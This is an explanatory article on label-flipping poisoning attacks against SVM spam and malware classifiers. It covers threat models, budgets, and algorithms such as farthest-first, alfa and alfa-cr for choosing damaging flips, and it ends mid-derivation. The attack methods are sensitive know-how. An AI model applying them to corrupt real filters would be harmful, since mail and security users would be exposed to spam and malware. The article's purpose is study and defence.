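# Measuring how much error an attacker can cause by flipping training labels: experiments on synthetic, spam and malware data

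## What a label-flipping attack is and what an experiment on it measures

A label-flipping attack damages a machine-learning classifier by falsifying labels in its training data. A classifier is a program that sorts new cases into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, after training on examples that people or other programs have already sorted. Each training example consists of features, which describe the case (for an email, its words, links and sending address), and a label, which names its class. An attacker who changes some of the labels, and nothing else, can make the trained classifier misclassify future emails.

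Spam filters are the natural example because many of their labels come from the public. Google tells Gmail users in *Report spam in Gmail* that the service gets better at spotting similar emails as they report more spam, and it gives them a "Not spam" button for correcting mistakes. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes an early version of the system in which both the reputation scores of senders and the learned filtering rules relied heavily on these clicks. Google (2007) told users in a blog post that when many people mark an email as spam, the system soon starts to block others like it.

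Suppose a spammer opens a few hundred Gmail accounts, sends an advertisement for counterfeit pills to all of them, and clicks "Not spam" in each one. The filter's training data now contain spam labeled as legitimate mail. The next time the filter is trained, it adjusts to fit these labels, and similar advertisements start to reach real inboxes. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried this on Gmail. An attacker can also flip labels in the other direction. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who flags every legitimate email as spam while the defender is collecting data, so that the trained filter blocks mail its users want.

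### Training, testing and two kinds of error

Researchers usually experiment on a collection of labelled examples rather than a live filter. They split the collection into a training set of n examples, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which is not used in training. The test error is the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong, and it estimates how often the classifier will be wrong on new examples.

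To measure an attack's effect, the experimenter trains the same kind of classifier twice, once on the clean training set and once on the tainted training set, which is the same data after the flips. The experimenter then tests both classifiers on the same test set, whose labels stay correct. If the test labels were flipped too, the experiment could not separate damage to the classifier from errors in the labels used to score it.

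The same test error can result from different kinds of mistakes. In an invented test set of 400 spam messages and 600 legitimate ones, a filter trained on unflipped labels lets through 20 spam messages and blocks 6 legitimate ones, so its test error is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%. Its false negative rate, the share of malicious cases that it passes as harmless, is 20 in 400, or 5%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it marks as malicious, is 6 in 600, or 1%. If an attack raises the test error to 10.6%, the filter may now be passing 100 spam messages, a false negative rate of 25%, while still blocking only 6 legitimate ones. Or it may be blocking 86 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of about 14%, while catching as much spam as before. A spammer wants the first outcome, and a saboteur might prefer the second.

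### The support vector machine

Early research on label flipping concentrated on one classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM that filters spam treats each email as a point, with one axis for each feature. With two features, it draws a line that has the spam on one side and the legitimate mail on the other. Many lines might do this, and the SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip, called the margin, around it. Real data seldom separate this cleanly, so the SVM allows some points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the line, but adds a penalty for each.

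In symbols, let $x_i$ be the features of example i and let its label $y_i$ be +1 for malicious and −1 for harmless. The SVM computes a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and classifies by its sign. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write the training problem as

$$\min_{w,b}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top w \;+\; C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

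The margin has width $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so a small first term means a wide margin. The second term adds up the penalties, which are called hinge loss. A spam message with a score of 3 is on the correct side of the line and well outside the margin, so its penalty is 0. A spam message with a score of 0.4 is on the correct side but inside the margin, so its penalty is 0.6.

Flipping the label of the message that scored 3 raises its loss from 0 to 4. Training can reduce that loss only by moving the boundary towards or past the message, which the SVM had classified correctly. The attack moves the boundary only through such changes in loss and leaves the features unchanged.

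The parameter C sets how much weight the SVM gives to fitting the training labels relative to keeping a wide margin. A large C pushes the SVM to fit every label, including flipped ones, while a small C keeps the margin wide and leaves a few points misclassified. The objective doesn't distinguish a flipped label from a correct label on an unusual point.

The solution has a second form, which matters for attacks:

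$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

In a support vector machine, every training example has a weight $\alpha_i$, and the examples with weights above zero are the support vectors. The other examples play no part in classifying new cases, which scikit-learn's guide *Support Vector Machines* lists as an advantage because it saves memory. An attacker can still use these zero-weight examples to change the boundary. Deleting one leaves the boundary where it was, but flipping its label puts it on the wrong side of that boundary, where the conditions for a solution require it to have the full weight C. The old solution no longer meets those conditions, so training has to find another.

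The kernel k measures the similarity between two examples. The linear kernel, $k(x,z)=x^\top z$, gives straight boundaries. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, $k(x,z)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-z\rVert^2)$, equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Each support vector therefore mainly affects how nearby examples are classified, which lets the boundary curve. A flipped label can bend an RBF boundary in one place, but with the linear kernel it can only shift or tilt the whole boundary.

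### Chance errors, chosen errors and other ways to poison data

Labels can be wrong even without an attacker. Taylor and colleagues note that many users never report anything, so if fewer than half the recipients of a new spam campaign label it, carelessly chosen training data could label most of that campaign as legitimate mail.

Researchers usually model honest mistakes as random label noise, where labels are flipped by chance without regard to the classifier. Adversarial label noise consists of flips that an attacker chooses to do harm. The same number of wrong labels can have quite different effects in the two cases, because random flips fall on both sides of the boundary and partly cancel out, while an attacker can pick flips that all push the boundary the same way. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert criticized most earlier work for assuming random errors or restricting the noise to certain families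 of distributions, without considering what an adversary would do.

An attack experiment can also flip the same number of labels at random, for comparison. Comparing the two test errors separates the harm caused by the attacker's choice of labels from the harm that wrong labels cause in general. Real mistakes probably lie somewhere between random flips and an attacker's flips. In the unreported spam campaign at Google, for example, nobody is trying to corrupt the filter's training data, but the wrong labels all fall on one kind of message.

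Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which is any attack on training data. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts these attacks by what the attacker alters. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to the features but leaves the labels alone, which is suitable when an expert or an automatic procedure assigns them. In other attacks, the attacker changes both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data and later adds it to new cases to cause the error.

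Attackers can also add training examples. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov inject specially crafted points into an SVM's training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter, by controlling a small share of its training messages. Their emails were correctly labeled as spam but contained many words from ordinary correspondence, so training on them caused the filter to misclassify legitimate mail that used the same words.

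One advantage of label flipping for an attacker is that it leaves no strange-looking artefacts in the data, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. However, anyone who compares a flipped label with its example can see the mistake.

A fair objection to this model is that an attacker would first have to break in to alter stored data. For that reason, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets its attacker add examples but not alter existing ones. The example of the spammer with the "Not spam" button partly supports the objection, since those clicks attach false labels to new messages and leave old records alone. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines label flipping broadly enough to cover both changing existing labels and adding new examples with false ones. Most experiments use the narrower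 version, in which the attacker may flip at most L labels (the budget) in a fixed set of n examples. Flipping L labels is similar but not equivalent to adding L mislabelled messages, because each flip also removes a correct example.

### The attacker's problem

What is the most harm an attacker can do with L flips? Write $y_i$ for the correct labels, $z_i$ for the labels after the attack, and $R(f)$ for the error rate of a classifier f on clean new cases. In the formulation of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, lightly simplified, an indiscriminate attack, one meant to raise the error on all new cases, solves

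$$\max_{z\in\{-1,+1\}^n} R(f_z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_z=\mathrm{SVM}\bigl(\{(x_i,z_i)\}_{i=1}^n\bigr),\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[z_i\ne y_i]\le L.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[z_i\ne y_i]$ equals 1 if label $i$ is flipped and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses flips to maximise error. To evaluate each set of flips, the attacker has to train the SVM on the tainted labels, because the defender will do the same, minimising the SVM objective in the belief that the labels are right. An optimisation problem that contains another in this way is called a bilevel optimisation problem.

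Because the problem is nested, an attacker can't reliably find the best 20 flips by ranking the examples according to how badly the current classifier would do if each were flipped. Any flip can change the classifier, and therefore the effect of every other flip. Two flips that do little separately may move the boundary a lot together, and two strong ones may be redundant. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert therefore argue that the attacker must predict how the whole set of flips will affect the defender's training.

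Trying every possible set of flips works only for tiny budgets. With 200 training examples and a budget of one flip, the attacker retrains the SVM 200 times. Pairs take 19,900 retrainings, and triples about 1.3 million. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation. There were more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations to try, so a faster computer would not have helped much. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known exact method runs in a manageable time on every large case.

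Another obstacle is that $R$ refers to future cases, which neither the attacker nor the defender can see. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues therefore replace the true test error with a surrogate objective, a quantity that is easier for the attacker to optimise. Their surrogate is the SVM's own objective, except that the classifier is trained on the tainted labels z and the hinge loss is then computed on the same examples with the correct labels y. A high value means that the tainted classifier predicts the correct labels badly, at least on the training examples. Their attacks search for flips that make this value large, but the search methods are not guaranteed to find the best set.

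### Why the measured damage is a lower bound

An attack experiment thus ends with one particular set of flips, S, and the test error $E(S)$ that it causes. Let $E^*(L)$ be the highest error that any set of at most L flips could cause. Since S is one of those sets,

$$E(S)\;\le\;E^*(L).$$

The experiment gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. The bound equals the worst case only if S is the best set for the attacker, and the experimenter normally can't tell whether it is.

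If flipping 20 training labels raises a spam filter's test error from 3% to 30%, this shows that the filter is vulnerable to 20 flips. If the error rises only to 4%, the filter may be robust or the attack may be poor. Similarly, when one classifier has a smaller increase in error than another under the same attack, it may be more robust, or the attack's surrogate objective may suit the other classifier better. Running several attacks and keeping the most harmful result gives a tighter lower bound on the error an attacker could cause, but it doesn't give an upper bound.

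In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They were writing mainly about attacks that alter the inputs of a trained classifier, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on training data. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that the space of possible poisoning attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that withstands the known ones may still fail against a new one.

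Only a proof can give an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause. Steinhardt and colleagues pair an attack with an approximate upper bound for attackers who add examples, and when the two figures are close, they leave little uncertainty about the worst case. For label flips, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves the nested problem exactly for SVMs with any kernel, though the computation required grows with the number of labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest number of flips that changes a prediction in certain voting systems.

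The bound also has two conditions. First, it applies to error on cases that weren't used to choose the flips. If an attacker tunes the flips to the test set used for the reported result, the measured error may not hold on new cases. Second, "worst case" refers to the attacker the experimenter assumes. The error measured for an attacker who knows everything can be lower than the most that attacker could cause, but still higher than any a spammer with partial knowledge would cause.

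### Where the experiments come from

Researchers studied poisoning before they studied label flipping. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Cinà and colleagues credit the label-flip attack to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), which was motivated by spam filtering and intrusion detection. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov chose flips by rules of thumb and described their study of SVMs as preliminary. A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, at the Technical University of Munich, stated the task as a nested optimisation and derived an algorithm from a relaxed version of it. The two groups then wrote a joint paper, published by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues in *Neurocomputing* in August 2014, which improved both earlier attacks, added two new ones and tested them on synthetic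 and real data. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm perfectly and that every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit. They left attackers with limited knowledge of the training data to future work.

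## Specifying the attacker: aim, knowledge, access and budget

Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything, can change any label and wants to cause as many errors as possible. Changing any of these assumptions could change the error rate, even with the same classifier and the same number of flips. So experimenters have to describe the attacker before choosing any flips and publish that description with the result.

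*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal determines the quantity to maximise, while knowledge and capability constrain the attack. For label flips, capability means which labels the attacker can reach and how many of those they can change.

A full description of an attacker can be short. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of backdoors planted by changing only labels, lets the attacker flip the labels of 1,500 of the 50,000 training images, or 3%. The attacker can't change the images, knows the trigger, and has the resources to train models on the same images.

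### Aim

Xiao and colleagues call the aim of an indiscriminate attack denial of service, because people stop using a filter that is wrong too often. A targeted attacker wants errors on chosen cases or on one class, and usually wants the classifier to keep working well on everything else.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried both aims in their attacks on SpamBayes. For the indiscriminate attack, they filled each email with a whole dictionary. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, SpamBayes blocked so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using the filter. In the targeted attack, the attacker wanted to block one email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sent spam containing words likely to appear in it. When the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word and added 100 emails to a mailbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the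 chosen email 32% of the time.

These attackers couldn't choose the labels. Nelson and colleagues noted that if attack emails were labelled as legitimate, stronger attacks could put spam in the inbox. A "Not spam" button lets an attacker apply that label.

The simplest targeted label-flipping attack relabels one class as another. *GShield* (2025) describes attackers who relabel every example of a source class in their own data as a target class. They want the model to confuse those two classes without a noticeable loss of overall performance.

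The attacker's aim determines what the experimenter should measure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test emails come from one campaign for counterfeit pills. An attack that gets all 10 past the filter gives the spammer everything they wanted but raises the overall test error by at most one percentage point. An experiment on a targeted attack therefore needs a separate error rate for the chosen cases, as well as the overall rate to show whether anyone would notice the attack.

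Papers define the two aims differently. Biggio and colleagues classify an attack that gets any spam message through as indiscriminate, because the attacker doesn't care which message it is, even though all the errors fall on one class. They also use "availability violation" for an attack that causes many errors of both kinds, whereas Nelson and colleagues use it for false positives only. Comparing results by the error rate the attacker was trying to raise is therefore safer than comparing them by the name of the attack.

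### Knowledge

Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters, and its decisions on cases the attacker submits. Someone who flips labels acts before the final classifier exists, so its parameters matter less than the data, features and algorithm used to train it. An attacker who has all three, including the algorithm's settings (such as C and the kernel), can rehearse the attack exactly by flipping some labels, training the classifier as the defender will, and checking the result.

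An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can train a substitute model. A spammer might collect spam and legitimate mail from their own accounts, train a classifier on it, and search for the kinds of flips that damage this classifier most. They would then make similar flips among the real labels they can reach, hoping the real filter reacts the same way. To simulate this attacker, an experimenter has to keep the substitute data separate from the real training data. The attack code can use only the substitute data and the reachable examples, and the experimenter measures the damage on a classifier that the code had no access to.

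Some evidence suggests that substitutes work. Biggio and colleagues found that an attacker could reliably get malicious samples past an SVM by practising on a substitute trained on other data. But that attack altered the samples after training, which is probably easier to do with a substitute than label flipping is. The substitute has to resemble the real classifier around the samples the attacker wants to disguise, whereas a label-flipping attacker has to predict how retraining will move the boundary.

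El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, outline a label-flipping attack that uses a substitute model. The attacker knows the type of model but not its current parameters, trains a local copy on the data they control, and tries out flips on it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect this to do less harm than an attack with full knowledge, but they didn't test it.

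Partial knowledge can still help an attacker a lot. In the targeted attack on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues varied how much of the target email the attacker could guess. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

Most studies nevertheless assume full knowledge, partly because it represents the worst case. Another reason is that a defender who tests only against ignorant attackers is relying on secrets that can leak. Biggio and colleagues call this security through obscurity and recommend assuming that the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume full knowledge so that their results can be compared with earlier work, which did the same. The assumption also spares the experimenter an arbitrary decision about which parts the attacker knows.

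The worst-case argument needs a qualification. An attacker with full knowledge can choose any set of flips that a less informed attacker could, so if both search perfectly, the informed one does at least as much damage:

$$E^*_{\text{full}}(L)\;\ge\;E^*_{\text{partial}}(L).$$

Biggio and colleagues conclude that an analyst can compute a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack by assuming the attacker has full knowledge. This is right if the analyst finds the best attack, but an approximate search, even with full knowledge, can miss a set of label flips that a less informed attacker finds by chance.

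When the experiment includes a defence, the description should also state whether the attacker knows about it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests an attacker who has both the statistic the defender uses to find suspicious labels and the defender's scoring code. This attacker chooses which examples to flip but not which wrong label to give them, so the paper reports the result as a lower bound on what a defence-aware attacker could achieve.

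### Access: who sets the labels

An attacker may not need to break into anything if the defender collects labels from outsiders. The best-documented case is the false "not spam" reports sent to Gmail, where Bursztein counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any of the attempts worked.

Spammers were doing this to webmail providers years earlier. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used bots to control many compromised accounts and had them vote "not spam" on incoming spam. It reports that these votes led filters to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers' internet addresses could keep sending for longer. Spammers can also open new accounts. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2007 that spammers were using programs to create thousands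 of accounts, and that they got past the puzzles meant to stop this by having people, some of them paid, solve them.

Feedback can also do harm when people report good content as abusive. Bursztein treats this as a separate kind of attack and lists taking down competitors and getting revenge among the motives.

Some security tools take labels from the people who submit files for checking. Xiao and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, which may ask users to confirm its verdicts and then learn from their answers. An attacker could add a false label by submitting a malicious PDF and saying it is safe.

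Malware researchers often take labels from antivirus programs instead. VirusTotal is a website that scans submitted files with many of these programs and shares the results. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), an American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an incident there called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for money. Many samples, all with the same compile time, had reached the site within a short period. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one original file into many variants. Some variants wouldn't run but still received the family's label.

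In the VirusTotal incident, the unknown actor added new files and left existing labels alone, so it was not strictly a label flip. The false labels came from the antivirus products, which classed broken programs as working ransomware. MITRE's entry gives no motive and no measurement of harm to any classifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that ordinary users can submit files to VirusTotal and that dataset builders take labels from it. Their experiments show that an attacker could exploit this to make malware detectors misclassify chosen programs. Antivirus labels also contain errors that no attacker caused.

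Other classifiers learn from labels that hired workers assign. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi write that an attacker can reach these labels by controlling some of the crowd workers, tampering with the labelling software, or working for the data provider with access to the label field. Xiao and colleagues mention websites that pay people to carry out spam campaigns on social networks. Researchers have used data from these sites to train classifiers that detect such campaigns, so the site administrators can pollute the training data. An attacker can also break in, or tamper with a dataset before the victim obtains it, and MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers both.

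In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. A dishonest participant therefore controls all of their own labels and usually much else. *AntiFLipper* (2025) assumes that attackers can falsify labels but can't alter the training code, the update or the accuracy figure they report. It acknowledges that enforcing these limits requires protected software or hardware on every participant's device. If the defender can't enforce them, an experiment limited to label flips will understate what a dishonest participant could do.

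The Gmail reports and the VirusTotal entry are good evidence that people try to corrupt labels. Neither gives the share of training labels that the attackers changed, so they are little help in setting a budget. A budget of 3% or 20% of the labels is therefore an assumption, and it is better to test a range of budgets than to defend one figure.

### Budget: reach and flips

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the attacker's budget in two. Let k be the share of the data whose labels the attacker can reach, and b the largest share of those that they may flip. The largest share of all labels that they may flip is then

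$$\rho = k\,b .$$

In Xiao and colleagues' paper, the attacker can reach every label, so k = 1 and ρ = b = L/n. A spammer with a few hundred accounts has a small k but can choose any b up to 1.

The same ρ can describe very different attackers. With 10,000 training labels, ρ = 2% allows 200 flips. One attacker reaches 200 labels and may flip them all (k = 2%, b = 100%), while another reaches 2,000 and may flip a tenth of them (k = 20%, b = 10%). The second can search 2,000 examples for the 200 most damaging flips, but the first has no choice of which labels to flip if they use the whole budget. If there are two classes and the 200 reachable labels are a random sample, flipping them all is no different from random label noise.

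El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi saw this effect when they varied k and b separately while training a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Their attacker picked flips by a greedy rule. For the same ρ, a larger k often did more harm than a larger b, and when k was small, raising b made little difference. They suggest that a larger k gives the attacker more possible flips to choose from, while a small pool may contain few that do much damage.

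In their experiments, the attacker gets a new random subset of the data in each round of training, sees the model's current state and chooses again which labels to flip. An example can have a false label in one round and its correct label in the next, so their budget is not quite the same as a limit on stored labels. A spammer who clicks "Not spam" once, before training starts, can't change that label between rounds, so a budget of 5% in one setting is not equivalent to 5% in the other.

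Defenders can try to limit k directly. Bursztein advises preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for example by capping the number of examples from each user. The attacker then needs more accounts to supply the same number of examples, and getting them takes money or effort.

### When some flips cost more than others

Xiao and colleagues assume that every label is equally hard to flip, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a provider labels each message by a majority vote of the users who report on it. The attacker needs only one click to label a message as legitimate if it went only to their own accounts, but more than 1,000 clicks if 1,000 real users have already reported it as spam.

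To allow for this, the experimenter can give each flip a cost $c_i$ and limit the total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\mathbb{1}[z_i\ne y_i]\;\le\;B .$$

If every cost is 1 and B equals L, the budget is the ordinary limit of L flips. Setting a label's cost above B prevents the attacker from flipping it, so limited access is a special case of unequal costs.

Costs can change which flips are worth making. Suppose one kind of flip costs 1 unit and raises the test error by 0.1 percentage points, and another costs 5 units and raises it by 0.3. An attacker limited to one flip, whatever its cost, would choose the second kind. An attacker with a budget of 5 units would do better with five flips of the first kind, which would raise the error by 0.5 points if their effects added up, though they may not. An experiment that assumes equal costs can therefore exaggerate the danger if the most damaging flips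 also cost the most. This might happen if those flips involve blatant spam that many people have reported correctly.

Attackers also have to consider the risk of detection. *AntiFLipper* notes that they could flip only some of the labels they control, or coordinate so that no single attacker stands out, doing less damage in exchange for a better chance of going unnoticed. It doesn't calculate how much less damage they would do. In the notation above, such attackers choose a b below 1 even though nothing forces them to.

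### Which direction the labels move

Xiao and colleagues let their attacker flip labels in either direction. A spammer with a "Not spam" button may only want to relabel spam as legitimate, and flipping labels in only one direction can help the attacker. A short calculation shows how much damage one-way flips can do even when the attacker picks the messages at random.

Let p be the true probability that a message with certain features is spam. Suppose that the attacker flips a fraction η of the spam labels to "not spam", chosen by chance, and leaves the labels of legitimate mail alone. Among training messages with these features, the share that still has a spam label is $(1-\eta)\,p$. An ideal learner, with unlimited data, would estimate this share exactly and mark a message as spam when it exceeds one half. In terms of the true probability, the learner marks a message as spam only when

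$$p \;>\; \frac{1}{2(1-\eta)} .$$

With no flips, the threshold is at its correct value of 0.5. At η = 0.2 it rises to 0.625. A message with a 60% chance of being spam then gets through, because only 48% of the training messages like it are labeled spam. At η = 0.5 the threshold reaches 1, and the filter catches nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

η is a share of the spam, not of all the data. If spam makes up a share π of the training set, the attacker flips a share ρ = πη of all labels. The same η is therefore much cheaper for the attacker when spam is rare:

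| Share of spam labels flipped (η) | Threshold for marking as spam | Share of all labels flipped if 40% of the data is spam | Share of all labels flipped if 10% is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 5% |

A paper that reports "50% of spam labels flipped" and another that reports "5% of labels flipped" could be describing the same attack.

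Random flips in both directions, by contrast, don't change the ideal learner's decisions if they affect the same fraction ε of each class and ε is below one half. The share of spam labels among messages of this kind becomes $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, which is above one half exactly when p is, so the learner's threshold stays at 0.5. Real classifiers have limited data and do suffer from such noise, but the comparison shows that the direction of the flips can matter as much as their number. Comparing a one-way attack with random flips in both directions changes both the choice of examples and the direction. A second baseline, with random flips in the attacker's direction only, separates the two effects.

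One-way flips also move the two error rates in opposite directions. As the threshold rises, the filter lets more spam through (a higher false negative rate) and blocks less legitimate mail (a lower false positive rate). Flipping a fraction η of the legitimate labels to spam lowers the threshold and has the opposite effect on both rates. At η = 0.2 the threshold drops to 0.375, and at η = 0.5 the filter blocks every message that has any chance of being spam.

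A targeted attacker can get the same result with far fewer flips by concentrating them. For example, a training set of 100,000 messages might include a campaign of 500 nearly identical ones, all certainly spam. If the attacker flips the labels of 251 of them, fewer than half are still labeled spam, and an ideal learner that can tell the campaign apart from other mail will let the whole campaign through. This changes about 0.25% of the training labels. The filter treats all other mail as before, so its overall test error barely changes.

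## Choosing which labels to flip

To hide a campaign of 500 identical messages, an attacker can flip any 251 of their labels. An attacker who wants to raise the error on all mail has a harder choice, because some flips move the boundary much more than others and some cancel each other out. Even a small training set offers too many options to try. The number of ways to choose 20 labels out of 200 is

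$$\binom{200}{20}=\frac{200!}{20!\;180!}\approx 1.6\times10^{27}.$$

A computer that trained a thousand SVMs per second would take about 50 quadrillion years to test every possible set of labels to flip. Practical attacks therefore test a tiny fraction of the sets, or none. They differ in how they find candidate sets and in what they measure to compare them.

### Random, nearest and farthest flips

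The simplest method is to flip L labels at random. This needs no training, but the damage varies between draws, so the experimenter has to repeat it and say how they combined the results. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert averaged 60 repetitions in their tests on real data. Xiao and colleagues kept the most harmful of ten random draws in their tests on synthetic data.

The average error over random draws estimates the harm that chance mislabelling does, while the worst of ten draws is already a weak attack. An algorithm that beats the worst draw by a given margin has therefore achieved more than one that beats the average by the same margin. If the errors from single draws are roughly normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean error of 5% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average baseline would be 5% and the worst-of-ten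 baseline about 6.5%.

For the nearest-first and farthest-first baselines, the attacker trains a single SVM on the clean labels, ranks the examples by their distance from its boundary, and flips the L nearest or the L farthest. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compare nearest-first flips to the mistakes of a thoughtless labeller, who gets the hard cases wrong, and farthest-first flips to the work of a malicious one, who deliberately mislabels the easy cases.

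Farthest-first usually does more damage because of the hinge loss. Let $m_i=y_i f_y(x_i)$, where $f_y$ is the SVM trained on the clean labels. $m_i$ is positive when the SVM classifies example $i$ correctly, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. At $m_i=0.1$, a flip raises the loss only from 0.9 to 1.1, so moving the boundary in retraining would reduce the loss only a little. At $m_i=3$, a flip raises the loss from 0 to 4, as in the earlier spam example.

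But a large initial loss doesn't guarantee a large change in test error. With an RBF kernel, a flipped label mostly affects predictions near that example, and few new cases may fall near the most remote training examples. Xiao and colleagues found that farthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs but not against RBF ones. On some datasets, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's farthest-first flips also pushed the error of an RBF SVM above 50% on a test set with equal numbers of both classes. They count this against the method, because reversing the classifier's answers would make it useful again.

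### alfa: alternating between the labels and the classifier

Farthest-first takes no account of how the SVM will change once the labels are false. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert designed alfa (adversarial label flip attack) to predict that change. Let $J(f,z)$ be the SVM's training objective for a classifier f, with the hinge losses calculated from the labels z. The attacker looks for the tainted labels z, within the budget, that solve

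$$\min_{z}\;\; J(f_z,z)-J(f_y,z).$$

The first term is small when the SVM trained on the tainted labels fits them well, and the second is large when the clean SVM fits them badly. So the attacker wants false labels that strongly contradict the clean SVM but that a retrained SVM can fit.

This formulation gets around the conflict in the original nested problem, where the attacker maximises a loss and the defender minimises one. Training also minimises $J(f,z)$, so the attacker can search for the labels and the classifier in a single minimisation. That is still too hard to solve exactly, and alfa alternates between its two halves:

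1. Train an SVM on the clean labels. For each example, record the hinge loss with the correct label and with the flipped one.
2. Keep the current classifier fixed and find the L flips that lower the objective most. This is a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear limits.
3. Keep the flips fixed and retrain the SVM on them, which is a quadratic program.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing, then flip the L labels that the last linear program ranked highest.

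The linear program allows fractional flips, with a value $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example. When every flip costs the same, though, it has a solution without fractions, and the attacker can find it by sorting. Let $D(m)=\max(0,1+m)-\max(0,1-m)$ be the extra loss from flipping an example with score m. If its score is $m_i$ under the clean SVM and $m_i'$ under the current tainted one, flipping it improves the objective by

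$$D(m_i)-D(m_i').$$

Before the first retraining there is no tainted SVM, so alfa sets the tainted SVM's losses to zero. The improvement is then $D(m_i)$, which increases with $m_i$, so alfa first chooses the examples farthest on the correct side of the boundary. This initial choice is very close to farthest-first, and alfa then revises it.

For instance, suppose message A has a score of 3 under the clean SVM and message B has a score of 2. On the first pass, flipping A gives an improvement of 4 and flipping B gives 3, so the attacker flips A. After retraining, A's score is still 2.5, so the new SVM still gives it its true label, while B's score has fallen to −1. The improvement is now 0.5 for A and 5 for B, so the attacker flips B instead.

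alfa is cheap. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that it typically settled within 5 to 10 iterations and that their MATLAB program took about 3 seconds for 300 examples. Their version also accepts a different cost for each flip, in which case the linear program favours flips with a large improvement per unit of cost.

Alfa's main weakness is that neither term in its objective measures the loss on correct labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert assume that an SVM with a low loss on the tainted labels will have a high loss on the original ones, and therefore on new cases. The procedure converges because neither of its alternating steps makes the objective worse, but it can stop too early, and a different starting point might have led to a better set of flips. In their tests, farthest-first needed fewer flips than alfa to reduce the accuracy of some linear SVMs to chance.

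### alfa-cr: following the gradient

Xiao and colleagues' alfa-cr, where "cr" stands for continuous relaxation, directly tries to increase the tainted SVM's loss on the correct labels, $J(f_z,y)$. A label normally has to be +1 or −1, so it can't be changed gradually. alfa-cr lets it take any value in a range, such as 0.4, so that the attacker can calculate how a small change in each label would affect the loss. The attacker then uses gradient ascent, adjusting all the labels at once in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

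The calculation has to predict how the SVM will respond to a small change. A trained SVM divides the examples into those exactly on the edge of the margin, those inside it or on the wrong side (with weight $\alpha_i=C$), and those safely outside it (with weight 0). alfa-cr assumes that no example changes group. Every example s on the edge must then stay there, and the weighted labels must still add up to zero:

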